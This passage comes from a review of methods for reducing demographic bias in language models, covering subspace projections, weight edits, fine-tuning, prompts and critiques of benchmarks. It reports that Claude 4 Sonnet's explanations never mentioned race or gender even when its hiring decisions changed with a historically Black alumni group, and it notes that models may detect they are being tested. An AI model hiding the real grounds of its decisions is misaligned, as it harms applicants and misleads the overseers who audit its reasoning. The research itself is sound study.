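$$h' = h - (u^\top h - b)\,u,$$

where $b$ is the midpoint between the two groups' averages along $u$. This is an orthogonal projection followed by adding the constant vector $bu$, which sets the component along $u$ to the midpoint instead of 0.

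In early trials, projection without the constant worked in Gemma 2 27B and Mistral Small 24B, but it left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers. With the constant, the edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every setting and usually below 1 point. Accuracy on MMLU fell by 0.1 points in Mistral Small, 0.5 in Gemma 2, 1.1 in Gemma 3 27B and 3.7 in Gemma 3 12B. A plain weight edit adds no constant, so it corresponds to the version that failed in Gemma 3, though it might do less harm there if it covered fewer layers.

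The edit also reduced bias when the résumés gave no names. Models favoured candidates who belonged to an alumni group of Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those from Georgetown or Emory. Removing directions estimated from explicit information about race and gender reduced this gap. Reading the models' explanations would not have revealed the problem. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when only the alumni group changed, and its reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

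Nguyen and Tan (2025) had less success with two small models in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*. They had Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B decide on invented applicants for university places and jobs, whose names suggested one of four racial groups. They then searched for a "race subspace", the part of the activation where a change would affect the decision in the same way as changing the name. In Gemma, the best one had 500 of the 2,048 dimensions.

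The table shows the results of editing this subspace at one layer. The bias score measures how much decisions vary with race for applicants with the same qualifications. It runs from 0 to 50, and lower is better.

| Change to Gemma 2B | Admissions: bias score | Admissions: accepted (%) | Hiring: bias score | Hiring: accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.5 | 55 | 8.6 | 64 |
| Prompt: do not discriminate | 19.6 | 30 | 20.3 | 44 |
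| Set the subspace to its average | 5.8 | 60 | 5.3 | 67 |
| Project out the subspace | 2.6 | 63 | 0.0 | 0 |
| Project out 500 random dimensions | 0.0 | 0 | 0.0 | 0 |

Projection gave the best usable result in admissions, but in hiring it made the model reject everyone. Rejecting everyone produces a perfect bias score, so the acceptance rate matters too. Moving the activations to an average was safer than setting part of them to zero, as in Karvonen and Marks's experiments.

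The random projection shows how much damage a deletion of this size can do on its own. DAMA's edit of LLaMA 65B deletes a similar share of each edited layer's output, but not of the whole residual stream.

The race subspace also depended on the wording of the task. Averaging over the admissions subspace reduced bias in hiring by 63%. But when the applicant's details appeared as a bulleted list instead of a paragraph, the same edit made the model reject nearly everyone. Nguyen and Tan conclude that editors may need a separate solution for each setting. DAMA could have a similar weakness, because its pronoun tests include no new templates.

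More recent models may need a different correction. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) sent 24,024 pairs of applications to each of 14 widely used models. Every model released in 2024 or later either showed no significant racial gap or favoured Black-sounding names, by up to 3 percentage points. The results for gender followed the same pattern. But the pattern does not hold for every model and task. Gemma 2B, also released in 2024, favoured White applicants over Black ones in Nguyen and Tan's tests.

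### Prompts, steering, fine-tuning and other weight edits

Lin and colleagues provide the most direct comparison between a weight projection and fine-tuning, because they used OmniDebias for both. Instead of deleting the bias subspace once, the fine-tuned version trains Janus for five passes through the data, with a penalty on the share of each activation that lies in the subspace. After each pass, it estimates the subspace again. The results were as follows:

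| Measure | Original | Projection | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text distance, race | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Text distance, economic status | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Text perplexity | 7.74 | 8.91 | 7.87 |
| Image parity, gender | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Caption skew, gender | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Caption skew, race | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.19 |

Fine-tuning did somewhat better on text and raised perplexity only a little, while projection did slightly better on two of the three caption measures. The LoRA run in the DAMA experiments did far more damage than this fine-tuning did, so the training objective and settings seem to matter at least as much as whether one projects or trains.

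A recent weight edit uses neither projection nor training. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing*, wanted models to stop obeying instructions to be sexist. They wrote 25 questions about gender and paired each with an order to answer in a sexist way and an order to answer fairly. For each entry $j$ of a matrix's input, they measured its average activity under the sexist orders, $n_j^F$, and under the fair ones, $n_j^T$. They then gave each weight the score

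$$s_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\frac{r\,n_j^F - n_j^T}{1 + r}.$$

With $r = 0.6$, the score is positive only if the entry is at least 1.7 times as active under the sexist orders. The method picks the highest-scoring 4% of weights in each attention and feed-forward matrix and multiplies them by a constant. For Llama 3.1 8B the constant was −0.25, which flipped their signs and shrank them to a quarter of their size. Unlike a projection, this edit changes scattered entries and doesn't block a particular direction.

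Five models with one to eight billion parameters then received 116 new questions with orders to answer in a sexist way. An AI judge found these average shares of sexist answers:

| Method | Sexist answers |
|---|---|
| None | 57.9% |
| Activation steering at one layer | 50.9% |
| Added instruction to answer fairly | 30.2% |
| Weight edit | 24.3% |
| Weight edit and added instruction | 11.9% |

The edit outperformed the added instruction by 5.9 points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.2). For individual models, the difference was statistically clear only in OLMo 2 1B. Perplexity rose by 4–14% and MMLU accuracy fell by up to about 5 points. Two of the models also became less likely to follow harmless style instructions, such as talking like a pirate.

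Human raters saw a smaller benefit than the AI judge did. In a preliminary check of 120 answers, the raters found sexist content in 53% of the original models' answers, 48% with the added instruction and 38% with the edit. The judge's figures for the same answers were 55%, 30% and 26%. The differences in the human ratings are not statistically significant, but the edit's advantage over the instruction is larger there than in the judge's ratings.

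Obeying an order to be sexist is a different behaviour from associating nurses with women. A model can obey such an order and still give fair answers when it receives no such order. Before the edit, the Llama, Phi and Falcon models in this experiment answered all 24 ordinary questions about gender helpfully. A model could also refuse every sexist order and still predict "she" after "The nurse laughed because", since that prompt contains no order to refuse.

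Part of the edit's effect also seems to be making the model less obedient in general. When prompts ordered Llama 3.1 8B to lie, the edit against sexism raised the share of honest answers from 38% to 75%, although none of the prompts used to build the edit concerned lying. Those prompts came in two sets that asked the same questions and differed only in their orders, so the method found the effect of the orders. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues did not test pronoun predictions or compare their edit with a weight projection, so the 24.3% figure is no basis for ranking their method against DAMA.

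Prompts are the easiest method to try, but they can backfire, as they did with Gemma 2B. Si and colleagues found that a general safety prompt lowered Mistral 7B's accuracy on BBQ from 87% to 77%. Anyone who controls the whole prompt can also remove a fairness instruction, while removing a weight edit requires access to the weights.

That permanence is a drawback if a company wants a model to ignore gender when ranking applicants but use it when translating their letters. The company can change a prompt for each task or customer, or switch off an activation edit such as Jahan's projection of attention heads, but with a weight edit it would have to keep two copies of the model.

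Unlike SEA and the safety prompt, weight projections add no computation when the model runs. On Llama 2 7B, Si and colleagues measured an average of 8.6 seconds per answer without intervention, 10.2 seconds with linear SEA and 13.1 seconds with nonlinear SEA. The increase was partly due to the edited models writing longer answers. The safety prompt added 130 tokens to each request.

### How far to trust the benchmarks

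Much of the evidence for these methods comes from StereoSet, a benchmark with well-known critics. Chand and colleagues cite *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Blodgett et al., 2021) for the objection that such benchmarks reflect the norms of modern English-speaking societies. They also cite later criticism of StereoSet's spelling and grammar, and doubts about whether all of its "stereotypes" are harmful.

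A further problem is that the paired sentences in StereoSet can fail to be opposites. In one item, "My neighbor is Hispanic" is followed by either the stereotypical sentence "He doesn't speak English" or the anti-stereotypical sentence "He went to college and is a teacher". These differ in topic, length and vocabulary, and a model may prefer the first only because it is shorter. A better pair would differ only in whether the neighbour speaks English.

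Different measures also give conflicting results, as pronoun prompts and StereoSet did for DAMA, and simple and realistic hiring tests did for Karvonen and Marks. BiasEdit's results were much less consistent on StereoSet's longer items than its developers had reported for the shorter ones. A good score on one test is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave on another.

Flawed items matter less when a study compares the same model before and after an edit. If a model prefers one sentence because it is shorter, that preference should affect both scores and mostly cancel out of the difference. Such effects won't cancel if the edit also changes how the model responds to length or grammar, which an edit that deletes hundreds of directions could do. Even if they do cancel, the remaining difference may not measure anything harmful.

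A stronger reply is to test decisions with clear consequences. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* follows the method economists use to study human employers, sending matched applications under different names and counting who gets an interview. Nobody has to decide in advance which sentences are stereotypes, and a gap of three percentage points in interview rates is easy to interpret.

*HALF* (2025) takes a similar approach with 500 pairs of real job advertisements and anonymised résumés from a technology recruitment site. It compares a neutral version of each résumé with six versions that begin with a description such as "Arab female software engineer". The description makes the applicant's group unmistakable, but few applicants introduce themselves that way, and a model may detect that it is being tested. Using names is more natural, but names can suggest class or age as well. Karvonen and Marks point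 out that their tests usually lacked detailed job descriptions, which a real employer would provide.
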